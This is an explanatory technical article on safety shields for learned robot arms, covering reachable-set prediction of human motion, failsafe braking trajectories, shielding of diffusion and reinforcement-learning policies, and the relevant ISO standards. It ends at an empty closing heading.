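# Safety Shields for Learned Robot Arms: Checking Planned Motion Against Where a Person Could Be

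## Learned robot arms near people, and what a shield does

A safety shield for a robot arm is a program that runs between the software that plans the arm's movements and the motors. Many times a second, it calculates where a nearby person could be before the arm could stop. If the moving arm could touch the person, the shield brakes it; otherwise, the planned movement goes ahead. Some shields also allow contact that is too weak to injure. The idea grew out of factory safety, and it matters more now that many arms follow behaviour learned from data, which no engineer wrote or can fully inspect.

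### Learned manipulation policies

A technician programs a conventional industrial arm by steering it through the task with a handheld control, and the arm then repeats the same positions in the same order. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) notes in its technical manual that this motion is predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay the same.

A learned robot arm runs on a policy, a program that maps observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to actions, such as the next joint positions. The policy is nearly always a neural network. The arm's motion depends on what its sensors detect, so it can differ from one run to the next.

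One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated six-jointed arm this way. The arm had to reach a randomly chosen position on a table where a person was working. The policy's inputs were the arm's joint positions and speeds, the goal, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the robot's hand. The policy lost one point for every step that did not reach the goal.

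The other common way is imitation. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and the policy learns to produce similar motions. Diffusion policies, now a leading method of this kind, start from random noise and refine it over several rounds into a motion that resembles what the demonstrators did in a comparable situation. Vision-language-action models work similarly but also take a written command. Most of these policies output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of consecutive actions. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task produced chunks of 16 actions. The arm carried out the first six, at intervals of a thirtieth of a second, before the policy computed a new chunk from new images. The arm therefore follows a plan based on old images for about a fifth of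 a second, and a hand moving at two metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time.

### Why good average behaviour does not bound the worst case

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which is an average, so a policy can score very well and still do something dangerous in a situation that was rare or absent in training. Penalising collisions during training helps, but Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully trained policy that takes its highest-rated actions may still take an unsafe one. Thumm and Althoff reach the same conclusion about training methods that build in explicit safety constraints. Some of these methods produce very few violations, but none can rule them out.

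The demonstrations used to train a robot arm by imitation rarely include another person reaching across the workspace. A learned policy may behave erratically in a scene unlike its training data (an out-of-distribution scene), and diffusion policies are particularly prone to this.

Römer and colleagues ran learned policies on a real arm without a shield in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, picking a block out of a moving hand, and bringing a forkful of food to the mouth of a printed face. The policies completed the task in 79% of runs on average. In every one of those runs, the arm exceeded the safety limits at some point, and it was outside them 56% of the time. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast at a moment when the person could have reached it, not that it struck anyone, and the policies' training had included no information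 about the limits. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a task from demonstrations without learning to stay within safety limits.

More testing could supply the missing assurance, but it would take a very large number of trials. A policy that hits someone in one run out of ten still has about a 4% chance of completing thirty runs without hitting anyone. Using trials alone to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a hit, and the people in those trials would have to behave as people later do when the arm is in use.

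Another option is to train safety into the policy. *PACT* (2026) gives a diffusion policy further training to remove faults such as poking objects with the gripper or turning the gripper the wrong way. The retrained policy had higher success and safe-run rates than JM2D, a guardrail that works while the policy is running. This is a fair argument against relying only on runtime correction, and training may be enough where the worst outcome is a broken cup. But a high safe-run rate does not guarantee that a collision won't happen, and Thumm and Althoff hold that near people even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable. The two approaches can also be used together, since a shield needs to intervene less often when the policy behaves better.

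### Cages, light curtains and the two safety modes

OSHA's list of hazards for industrial robots includes being struck by the moving arm and having a limb trapped between the arm and other equipment. Traditionally, a fence keeps people away from the robot, and opening its gate stops the machine. Where workers need frequent access, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It projects a row of light beams and stops the robot when something interrupts them. In other installations, a scanner monitors fixed zones on the floor, and the arm slows when someone enters the outer zone and stops when someone enters the inner one.

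All of these take up space and slow the work. A barrier must stand far enough from the arm that nobody who crosses it can reach the arm before it stops, and the designer has to assume an unfavourable arm position and speed. A light curtain also adds a delay, typically 10 to 65 milliseconds according to *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets* (Pereira and Althoff, 2015), which describes cages and light curtains as expensive or bulky. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that where people have to work right beside the arm, engineers usually fix its speed low enough for the worst collision possible at that workplace. The arm then moves slowly even when nobody is near.

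In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization issued ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for people and robots working together. It describes four ways to do this: stopping the robot when a person enters, letting the person guide it by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force. Shields for robot arms build on the last two.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can touch it, though a person may walk up to a stopped arm and lean on it. In the strict reading that shields use, the arm slows down only so that it can stop in time. It often looks the way *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* describes it, as an arm that moves more slowly the closer a person comes. A light curtain is the crudest way to implement the mode. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) report in *A General Safety Framework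 for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that with earlier shields, which measure the person's position continuously, an arm can keep working while someone is only about 20 centimetres away.

Power and force limiting lets a moving arm touch a person if the contact is too weak to injure. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the arm could clamp it. A robot that takes objects from people's hands needs this mode, because a rule against all contact in motion would stop it just short of the hand. Most methods treat contact as possible at every moment, so they slow the arm even when the room is empty.

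ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now covers both modes in its new edition, published in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as a partly completed machine, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished installation, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. Part 2 has absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Its annex on the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring is binding, while its annex on contact limits is only informative. ISO/TS 15066 is still in print, but ISO now lists it as due for revision (ISO, 2016).

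Two features of the 2025 edition matter for learned arms. First, it avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An arm with gentle motors can still injure someone if its gripper holds a knife. Second, it covers only workplaces where the people present are working adults, and excludes consumer products, healthcare and places open to the public. A robot that feeds a patient or tidies a home kitchen therefore falls outside its scope. Researchers can apply the edition's two modes to such tasks, but they cannot claim conformity.

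### What a shield computes

Koenighofer and colleagues define a shield as a mechanism that gives formal safety guarantees by preventing unsafe actions at runtime. A shield can act before the learned program chooses an action, by giving it a list of safe ones, or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. Shields for robot arms generally act afterwards, letting an action through only once they have verified that it is safe and otherwise substituting a safe one, usually braking.

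Verification can be illustrated by a cyclist on a park path who notices a dog off its lead on the grass. The cyclist needs two seconds to stop, and the dog runs at ten metres per second at most. The dog's state is its position, speed and direction. Its reachable set two seconds from now contains every state it could be in then, whatever it does and wherever exactly it is now, since the cyclist can only judge its position roughly. Its reachable occupancy over those two seconds is all the ground that any part of the dog could cover, which is at most a disc with a radius of 20 metres, plus some allowance for the dog's length and the cyclist's misjudgement. If that disc touches the stretch of path the cyclist needs to stop, the cyclist should brake now.

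The disc is larger than it has to be, because no dog reaches top speed instantly and a hedge may be in the way. The disc is an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true one and may be bigger. The exact set is generally impossible to compute, whereas a disc takes one multiplication, and the error is harmless because it only makes the cyclist brake unnecessarily at times. The guarantee holds only if the dog runs no faster than ten metres per second.

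Many forecasts of human movement predict only what a person will probably do. They can be accurate in a factory, where people repeat the same motions. But Pereira and Althoff object in *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy* that such forecasts leave out reflexes and other unexpected movements, which are the ones that make shared work dangerous. A set that covers every possible movement grows very quickly with time, so a shield must look ahead only for the time the arm needs to stop, and must repeat the calculation often.

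The shield converts the movement chosen by the policy into an intended trajectory, a timed path for the joints. In each cycle, it takes the next small step of this trajectory and adds a complete braking manoeuvre, the failsafe trajectory, which starts where the step ends and in most arm shields slows the arm along the path it was already following. The step and the stop together form the monitored trajectory. From the latest measurement of the person, the shield computes the reachable occupancy of each body part up to the moment when the arm would be at rest, and it does the same for each link of the arm. Both consist of simple shapes, commonly capsules (cylinders with a half-sphere at each end), because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. If none of the person's shapes overlap the arm's, the arm carries out the step and the shield keeps the attached stop in reserve.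 If any overlap, or if the calculation takes too long, the arm follows the stop verified in the previous cycle. While the arm brakes, the shield keeps testing new trajectories, and the arm resumes as soon as one passes. An arm that starts from rest therefore always has a verified stop available, which the safety proof relies on.

The shield runs much faster than the policy. Thumm and Althoff give typical rates of five decisions a second for the policy and 250 checks a second for the shield, while Römer and colleagues run their shield at 1,000 checks a second. The slower policy can plan a detour around a person, while the shield reacts within milliseconds if the person suddenly reaches out.

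### Origins

The general technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In the classical version, which Koenighofer and colleagues review, the designer describes the world as a finite number of states and treats the environment as an opponent in a game. An algorithm works backwards from the accidents, marks every state from which the opponent could force one, and produces a table of permitted actions. Researchers applied such shields to grid worlds, board games and Atari games. The largest handle billions of states, but the positions and speeds of a six-jointed arm and a human body vary continuously, so a table cannot list them all.

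For arms, the decisive step was to compute sets during operation instead. Pereira and Althoff adopted reachable sets from work on autonomous vehicles and power grids. In 2015 they described an arm controller that plans, predicts and verifies its trajectory piece by piece, with the previously verified safe path as a fallback. The controller stops the arm without cutting power to the motors, because doing so each time someone comes near would waste the operator's time. They tested the method only in simulation, to find out whether the computation was fast enough for a moving arm. In a 2019 *Science Robotics* paper, Althoff, Giusti, Liu and Pereira applied online verification to modular robots, which are assembled from interchangeable parts and verify their own safety. Later shields adopted the paper's treatment of sensor delay and measurement error.

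None of this work yet involved a learned policy. Other groups had tried to make learned arms safe, for example by adding a layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. That method depends on an optimiser finding an exact solution in time, and human motion is hard to express as the constraints it needs. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff placed the failsafe planner beneath a policy trained by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation against recorded human movements. This was the first provably safe control of an arm by deep reinforcement learning in a human environment. Thumm and colleagues then extended the shield from speed and separation monitoring to power and force limiting.

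Diffusion policies were also difficult to shield because they output chunks of actions, while the earlier arm shields accepted a single goal position at which the arm would come to rest. An arm given a chunk would have either stopped at every waypoint or skipped the ones in between. Römer and colleagues solved this in 2025 by turning the whole chunk into one continuous trajectory before checking it, which led to the first provably safe deployment of diffusion policies in tasks with people. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich is an author of all of these arm papers since 2015, which gives the work unusual continuity but also means that the shields' designers have done much of the testing themselves.

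## Turning the policy's output into a trajectory with a stop attached

A policy's raw output doesn't specify the arm's motion fully enough for a shield to check it. Suppose the output is a new target angle for each of six joints. The gripper's route depends on whether the joints all finish together or each moves as fast as it can. The move could take a fifth of a second or two seconds, which can determine whether the gripper or a nearby hand reaches the same spot first. The targets also don't specify how the arm would stop if someone reached in partway through the move.

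A timed trajectory fills these gaps by specifying the position, speed and acceleration of every joint at every moment. The shield can then calculate which space each link will occupy and when. A real arm never follows its trajectory perfectly, so Thumm and colleagues assume a known maximum tracking error and allow for it in the arm's reachable occupancy.

That assumption only makes sense if the arm can physically follow the trajectory, which raw policy output doesn't guarantee. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), which describes a software platform for running vision-language-action models, lists the usual defects: small oscillations, a rough join with the previous chunk, and too much speed, acceleration or jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk strains and wears the mechanism. *Jerk-limited Real-time Trajectory Generation with Arbitrary Target States* (Berscheid and Kröger,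 2021) reports that some industrial arms, including Franka Emika's, shut down when their acceleration jumps.

### From a single goal to a timed motion

Thumm and Althoff's reinforcement learning policy outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each joint. The software multiplies it by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) and adds the joint's current angle to get a goal position. The policy sets a new goal every 200 milliseconds, and a joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second turns 0.4 radians in that time. Thumm and Althoff matched the maximum offset to this distance so that the next goal arrives while the arm is still moving. Every trajectory in their shield ends at rest, so with nearer goals the arm would halt after each action.

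A planner then computes the fastest motion from the arm's current state to the goal within set limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Berscheid and Kröger describe one such planner, Ruckig, an open-source program that later shields use. The fastest motion of a single joint has at most seven phases, each with the jerk at its limit or zero. In a typical move, the joint builds up acceleration, holds it, lets it fall to zero and cruises, then builds up deceleration, holds it and lets it fall to zero. The planner finds the shortest time for each joint, uses the slowest joint's time for the whole move, and slows the other joints so that all arrive together.

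The other joints can always slow down if they come to rest at the goal. A joint that must pass its target at a certain speed may not be able to arrive slightly later, because it needs room to get back up to that speed. This makes a motion through several points harder to plan than a motion to a single stop.

### From a chunk to a timed motion

Choosing how much of a chunk the arm carries out before the policy plans again involves a tradeoff. According to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), a shorter stretch lets the policy correct itself sooner with new images, but it takes more computation and creates more joins between independently generated chunks. Römer and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that predicts 50 actions at a time, and again used only the first six.

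The path-consistent safety filter, or PACS, is one such shield. In the version described, each action is a small change in the joint angles. PACS starts from the arm's measured position and adds the changes one after another to produce a list of waypoints. If a joint is at 0.50 radians and the first three changes are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, its waypoints are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60.

PACS then looks for the fastest trajectory that passes through all the waypoints in order while keeping each joint within its range and its limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. For the Franka arm in the experiments, these limits were 1.25 to 2 rad/s for speed, 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for jerk. The arm need not stop at a waypoint or reach it at the time the policy planned. Römer and colleagues state this explicitly in the first version of their paper, where the passing times are free as long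 as the waypoints keep their order. An engineer can therefore make the arm faster or slower by changing the limits, without altering the policy's actions.

Computing the trajectory takes about 5 milliseconds, but PACS does this only once per chunk. A single safety check takes 0.2 milliseconds, and PACS runs about 200 of them in the fifth of a second before the next chunk. If the arm has braked in the meantime, PACS discards the rest of the old path and starts the new waypoints from the arm's current position.

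The new timing may affect the policy. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) describes a system that also changes a chunk's timing but not its path, on the grounds that this only alters how fast the arm uses up the policy's actions. Römer and colleagues also avoid giving the policy joint speeds directly, so a slow arm does not produce unusual inputs. Neither argument covers tasks that depend on timing, such as reaching for a moving object, where an arm that slows down may arrive after the object has gone.

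Planners like Ruckig work from a starting state and a target state, and *GROOVE* (2026) points out that they need additional constraints to stay close to a chunk's intermediate path. The waypoints in PACS are such constraints, but the planner still chooses the curve between them. This choice affects how closely the arm follows the policy's plan, but it does not weaken the safety check, because the shield tests the curve that the arm will follow. In simulation, planning through the whole chunk raised task success by 28 percentage points compared with treating each action as a separate goal.

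### The monitored trajectory

The shield tests only one step of the intended trajectory at a time, with a complete stop attached. Verifying the whole trajectory at once would restrict the arm unnecessarily, as Beckert, Pereira and Althoff explain in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*. If I is the intended trajectory and F the failsafe trajectory, the monitored trajectory M is:

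- M(t) = I(t) for t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁
- M(t) = F(t) for t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

The time from t₀ to t₁ is one shield cycle, which lasts 4 milliseconds in Thumm and Althoff's shield and 1 millisecond in PACS. The failsafe trajectory takes over at t₁, starting from the arm's positions, speeds and accelerations at that moment so that the motion has no jump, and brings the arm to rest at t₂. The shield tests the whole interval from t₀ to t₂ and nothing beyond it, because speed and separation monitoring treats a stationary arm as safe. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, but they predict the person's movement very differently.

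If the arm is already braking, Beckert and colleagues plan a recovery manoeuvre that brings it back up to its planned speed. The monitored trajectory then consists of one step of this recovery followed by a new stop. Whether or not the arm is braking, the shield prepares and tests the next monitored trajectory while the arm is still carrying out the current step.

A planner can also build the stop in from the beginning. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020), every candidate motion includes its own failsafe manoeuvre, and the planner chooses among the candidates that avoid all obstacles. If it finds none in time, the arm continues with the previous plan, which ends in a stop. The paper considers only stationary obstacles. Its planner also chooses the motion, whereas a shield must take the motion a learned policy proposes and make it stoppable.

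### Braking along the path

Beckert and colleagues stop the arm by slowing its progress along its trajectory. The function q(s) gives the joint angles for each value of a path clock s, which normally runs at the same rate as real time. To brake, the shield reduces this rate from 1 to 0, and to recover, it raises the rate back to 1. Because all the joints share one clock, they slow down in proportion and the arm stays on its path.

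The rate cannot drop instantly, because the joints have to stay within their limits. If r is the clock rate, q′ and q″ are the first and second derivatives of the path with respect to s, and ṙ is the change in the clock rate per second, then:

- joint speed = q′ · r
- joint acceleration = q″ · r² + q′ · ṙ

In the second line, the first term is the acceleration the planned motion already requires, and the second is the braking. Together they must not exceed the joint's acceleration limit. A similar equation applies to jerk.

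This explains why a failsafe trajectory needs higher limits than an intended one. If the planned motion used all the available acceleration, a joint already slowing down at its limit could not brake any harder, and it would delay the other joints' stop too, since they all share one clock. Thumm and Althoff keep a large reserve by limiting intended trajectories to 2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³, which is gentle on the joints. Their failsafe trajectories may use 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³, the manufacturer's physical limits. The PACS experiments allowed these same failsafe values in ordinary motion on a different arm, so what counts as a hard stop depends on the robot.

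### Stops that leave the path

A failsafe trajectory can brake the arm along its planned path, steer it away from the person, or brake each joint independently as hard as possible. Staying on the path has practical advantages. The arm is still heading for its goal when it resumes. It also moves through no space that the planned motion would not have, so stopping won't make it hit the table if the planned path avoids it.

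*Online Planning of Path-Consistent Stop Trajectories for Collaborative Robotics* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in simulation. Each method ran 100 times with a seven-jointed arm on random trajectories, while a simulated person walked back and forth half a metre from the arm's base. Both methods computed the shortest stop that the motors' torque limits allowed.

| | Stop on the path | Stop off the path |
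|---|---|---|
| Average stopping time | 317 ms | 532 ms |
| Average number of stops per run | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Average time to finish a 10-second task | 19.8 s | 24.5 s |

The experiment shows that staying on the path need not make the stop slower, but it does not show that this is always the fastest way to stop. The off-path method brought the arm back to where the stop had begun, so the arm travelled in a small loop and took longer to come to rest. Joints that brake independently would not make this loop, and some could stop sooner than they do on a shared clock.

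Another possibility is to replace the policy's plan altogether. *RAIL* (2024) combines a diffusion policy with a separate backup planner, which takes over when the policy's plan is unsafe. In a simulated maze, the policy could find the way but ran into walls. The combination completed 95% of runs without hitting a wall, while the backup planner alone completed 49%. Unlike people, however, the walls do not move. Römer and colleagues also object that methods like this change the policy's actions considerably. This can lead a policy trained on demonstrations into positions that no demonstration covered.

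Braking along the path also has a drawback, because the arm cannot move out of a person's way. If it stops where a person needs to work, it stays there until the person moves or the policy chooses a different path.

### How the stopping time sets the look-ahead

The shield must predict the person's movement for as long as the arm needs to stop, and Thumm and Althoff's limits give an idea of how long that is. Suppose one joint turns at a steady 2 rad/s and brakes with up to 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³. The stop has three phases:

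1. The braking builds up to 10 rad/s² over 0.025 seconds, and the speed falls from 2 to 1.875 rad/s.
2. The joint brakes at 10 rad/s² for 0.175 seconds, and the speed falls to 0.125 rad/s.
3. The braking eases off over another 0.025 seconds, and the joint comes to rest.

A joint with starting speed v, acceleration limit a and jerk limit j takes v/a + a/j to stop, provided that it is moving fast enough to reach full braking. Here the total is 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 seconds. The speed falls symmetrically, so the average speed during the stop is half the starting speed, or 1 rad/s, and the joint turns 0.225 radians. A gripper 0.7 metres from the joint's axis travels about 0.16 metres before it stops.

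The next table compares this stop with two others and shows how far a hand could move in the same time at 2 metres per second, the top speed Thumm and Althoff assume for a person.

| Starting speed and braking limits | Stopping time | Gripper travel | Hand travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s, failsafe limits | 0.225 s | 0.16 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 rad/s, failsafe limits | 0.125 s | 0.04 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 rad/s, intended limits | 1.13 s | 0.79 m | 2.27 m |

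If the arm stopped within the gentle limits of the intended trajectory, the shield would have to predict more than a second ahead, and even a person two metres away could halt the arm. The hard stop cuts the prediction time to less than a quarter of a second. Slowing down also shortens it, so an arm can often keep moving slowly near a person when it could not at full speed.

The 0.225-second figure assumes a joint moving at constant speed, and some situations take longer. To keep the calculation quick, Beckert and colleagues subtract the largest acceleration anywhere on the planned path from the acceleration available for braking. If this joint's path uses the full intended limits at any point, their formula allows only a gentler stop, which takes about 0.31 seconds. The shield also needs one cycle to run its test and one for the intended step, which adds 8 milliseconds at 250 checks a second.

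In the basic example, the hand can travel nearly three times as far as the gripper before the arm stops. Most of the space the shield must keep free therefore depends on how it predicts the person's movement.

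## Computing every position a person could reach

The arm in the braking example needs 0.225 seconds to stop, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.45 metres in that time. A shield also has to predict where the elbows, head and torso could be, allow for sensor error, and finish the calculation within a few milliseconds. SaRA, an open-source program from the Technical University of Munich, does this for the whole body. It takes the measured positions of the person's joints and a time horizon, which is the robot's braking time plus any delay in the system. It returns balls and capsules that contain every position the person could reach within that time, provided the person stays within assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

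### Three models of a moving body

*SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses three separate models. The speed model limits how fast a joint can move. The acceleration model limits how quickly its velocity can change. The limb-length model limits the hand to within an arm's length of its shoulder. Pereira and Althoff had already derived all three for the arm in *A Cartesian-Space Method*, and kept the models separate because several simple sets are quicker to compute than one complex set.

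Let p be the measured position of a joint, u its measured velocity, and t the time since the measurement. The largest possible errors in p and u are e and f, and the assumed top speed and acceleration are V and A. Each model then gives a ball:

- Speed model: centre p, radius e + V · t
- Acceleration model: centre p + u · t, radius e + f · t + ½ · A · t²
- Limb-length model, for an arm: centre at the shoulder, radius e + V · t + upper-arm length + forearm length + hand radius, where V is the shoulder's top speed

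The speed model does not account for the joint's direction of motion, so its ball grows equally in all directions. The acceleration model starts from where the joint would be if it kept its present velocity and adds the furthest it could deviate from that position. That distance grows with the square of time, so the ball is small at first and very large later. The limb-length ball depends only on where the shoulder, or the hip for a leg, could go.

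The shield has to cover the whole interval until the robot stops. In the speed model, checking the final ball is enough, because it contains all the earlier ones. In the acceleration model, the ball's centre moves, so the final ball may not contain the starting position of a fast hand. Pereira and Althoff solve this by enclosing the first and last balls of the interval in a larger one.

### From joints to body parts

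The balls cover only the joints, so SaRA uses them to build volumes for 14 body parts. For the forearm, it computes one ball for the elbow and one for the wrist, encloses both in a capsule, and widens the capsule by the thickness of the arm. Because the forearm is straight, every point on the line between the elbow and wrist stays inside the capsule as long as each joint stays inside its ball. SaRA treats the torso, upper arms, thighs and shins the same way. The head, hands and feet have only one joint each, so SaRA widens that joint's ball instead.

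Schepp and colleagues use these values for the upper body:

| Body part | Top speed | Top acceleration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 m/s | 25 m/s² | 0.30 m |
| Torso | 2.0 m/s | 20 m/s² | 0.30 m |
| Upper arm, forearm | 2.0 m/s | 50 m/s² | 0.10 m |
| Hand | 2.0 m/s | 50 m/s² | 0.205 m |

The shield models the hand as a ball around the wrist. The ball's radius is the 95th-percentile hand length for British men, measured from the wrist to the tip of the middle finger. The ball covers the fingers whichever way they point, so the shield does not have to track them. It does not cover a long screwdriver or a plank the person is carrying, and about one British man in twenty has a hand longer than the radius.

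### Why one clear set is enough

All three models over-approximate, so each of their sets contains every position the person could reach. If the robot's capsules miss one of the sets, they also miss the person, even if they overlap the other two. SaRA therefore passes a motion as soon as it finds one set that the capsules miss.

Suppose a hand is at rest and the nearest part of the moving robot stays at least 1.2 metres from the wrist. Over 0.235 seconds, the acceleration model's ball grows to a radius of 1.6 metres and overlaps the robot. But to get that far, the hand would have to reach almost 12 metres per second, which the speed model rules out. The speed model's ball has a radius of only 0.68 metres and misses the robot, so the motion is safe.

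The rule can also reject a safe motion, because it requires at least one set to have no overlap with any part of the robot. Suppose the gripper overlaps the acceleration set but not the speed set, the robot's elbow overlaps the speed set but not the acceleration set, and both overlap the limb-length set. The person cannot reach the gripper or the elbow, yet the motion fails. A shield could avoid this by testing each robot link separately, but this requires more comparisons.

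The acceleration model needs the velocity of each joint as well as its position. If the sensors provide only positions, SaRA can still use the speed and limb-length models.

### The hand in the braking example

Schepp and colleagues assume a position error of 4 millimetres, a velocity error of 0.04 metres per second and a delay of 10 milliseconds. Including the delay, the horizon in the braking example is 0.235 seconds. The speed model's ball for the hand then has a radius of 0.004 + 2.0 × 0.235 + 0.205 = 0.679 metres. The assumed speed accounts for more than two thirds of this radius, and the position error for less than 1%.

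The table below compares the two models for a hand that starts at rest. The 0.135-second row uses the earlier example of a joint that starts at half the speed, again with the delay added.

| Horizon | Speed model | Acceleration model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.31 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.08 s | 0.37 m | 0.37 m |
| 0.135 s | 0.48 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.235 s | 0.68 m | 1.60 m |

The acceleration model is tighter only for about the first 0.08 seconds, which is shorter than most stops from a useful working speed. It stays tighter for longer with heavier body parts. For a torso at rest, with its limit of 20 m/s², it gives the smaller ball for almost 0.2 seconds. The model also helps when a hand is moving away from the robot, because the hand has to reverse before it can approach. For a hand withdrawing at 1 metre per second, the acceleration model's ball extends less far towards the robot for about 0.12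 seconds.

With these values, the limb-length ball always contains the arm's speed set, so the limb-length model never gives a tighter result for the arm. This is because the hand and shoulder have the same top speed, and the wrist is never further from the shoulder than the combined length of the upper arm and forearm. The ball is still useful as a quick first check, since a robot that stays outside it needs no further test.

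### How SaRA performed

Schepp and colleagues tested SaRA on a six-jointed arm that followed a fixed path while a motion capture system tracked a person's upper body. The person walked up slowly, threw punches at the end of the arm, aimed a headbutt at it, and put a box down beside it. SaRA stopped the arm before every potential collision, and the tracked markers always stayed inside all three sets.

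The horizon changed with the robot's speed. The braking time averaged 0.187 seconds and peaked at 0.528 seconds. At three moments in the slow approach, the horizons were 0.244, 0.416 and 0.010 seconds, giving hand balls with radii of 0.70, 1.04 and 0.23 metres. At the last of these moments, the robot had already stopped, so the horizon included only the delay. Schepp and colleagues note that a designer could use the longest braking time throughout, but the robot would then stop more often than necessary.

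A punch can exceed 2 metres per second without its marker leaving the set, so the punches test the speed limit less severely than they might seem to. At the average braking time, the wrist would have to travel about 0.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, an average of 3 metres per second, to leave the hand's ball. A punch covers hardly more distance than that, and a closed fist leaves part of the ball empty.

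In the headbutt test, which had the highest average times, computing the sets and comparing them with the robot's took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at most. Robot controllers typically run a cycle every 500 to 4,000 microseconds, so a shield can check several people per cycle. Even at the slowest measured speed, it could check ten people in a one-millisecond cycle.

### Modelling the arm as a chain

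SaRA treats each joint as if it could move independently, but a real elbow stays at a fixed distance from the shoulder and bends in only one direction. Pereira and Althoff's *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (2017) uses this structure in two kinematic models, which describe the arm as a chain of joints. One model has three rotations at the shoulder and one at the elbow. The simpler model has two rotations at the shoulder and a sliding joint that moves a ball enclosing the forearm toward or away from the shoulder.

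The limits for each joint come from recordings of 38 people aged 18 to 49 punching and swinging their arms as fast as they could. The recordings also showed that the possible acceleration depends on the arm's posture. For example, a fully bent elbow can only accelerate toward straightening. During operation, the program converts the measured pose into joint angles and computes the range each angle could reach under four sets of limits. It keeps the overlap of the four ranges and converts the result into a volume.

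The result is tighter because it leaves out postures that no arm can take. The four-joint model is tighter over very short horizons, but its volume grows faster over longer ones because enclosing the sweep of each rotating joint adds extra space. Neither model includes movement of the spine or shoulder blade, which also extends a person's reach.

The extra detail in a kinematic model takes longer to compute. In Pereira and Althoff's technical report, an earlier kinematic model took 0.46 milliseconds, while each of the three simple models took about 0.2. The 2017 models averaged less than 5 milliseconds. SaRA takes only a few microseconds, partly because it is written in C++, while the 2017 models ran in MATLAB, which is usually slower. A kinematic model also produces a more complicated shape, which takes longer to compare with the robot.

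### Why the standard gives both 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second

The guarantee depends heavily on the top speed assumed for the hand. SaRA uses 2.0 metres per second, a value from the 2019 *Science Robotics* paper on modular robots. The same figure appears in ISO 13855, the standard for how far safeguards must be from a machine. Other papers use 1.6 metres per second from the same standard, as Pereira and Althoff did for a comparison in 2017.

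Under ISO 13855, a designer finds the minimum distance between a safeguard and the hazard by multiplying an approach speed by the time the machine needs to stop, then adding several allowances. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the current edition's speeds as 2.0 metres per second for the upper limbs and 1.6 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, the designer may use the lower speed instead, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. Ignoring the allowances, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds would need 0.6 metres at the higher speed and 0.48 at the lower one, so the designer may use 0.5. The 2010 edition, which the older robotics papers cite, also switches between the two speeds at half a metre.

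The lower figure is therefore not a limit on how fast a hand can move. When the standard uses it for a person walking up to a machine, it often adds a separate allowance for an outstretched arm. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance, gives the example of a robot watched by a camera system with a response time of 0.3 seconds. A person could walk 0.48 metres in that time. If the camera can reliably detect only objects at least 7 centimetres across, it might miss an outstretched arm, so the guidance adds 0.85 metres for the arm and 0.12 metres for the sensor, giving a total of 1.45 metres.

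A shield that tracks the hand directly does not need the allowance for an undetected arm, but its speed limit has to apply to the hand's movement relative to the room, which combines walking and reaching. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second can extend a hand forward at only 0.4 metres per second before exceeding SaRA's limit.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, describes its approach speeds as time-tested and proven in practice. It covers people aged 14 and over, excludes running, jumping and falling, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. Those exclusions may be reasonable in a supervised workshop, but they also apply to any shield that takes its speed limit from the standard. A person who trips and falls towards the arm may move faster than the shield's calculation allows.

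### How fast hands move

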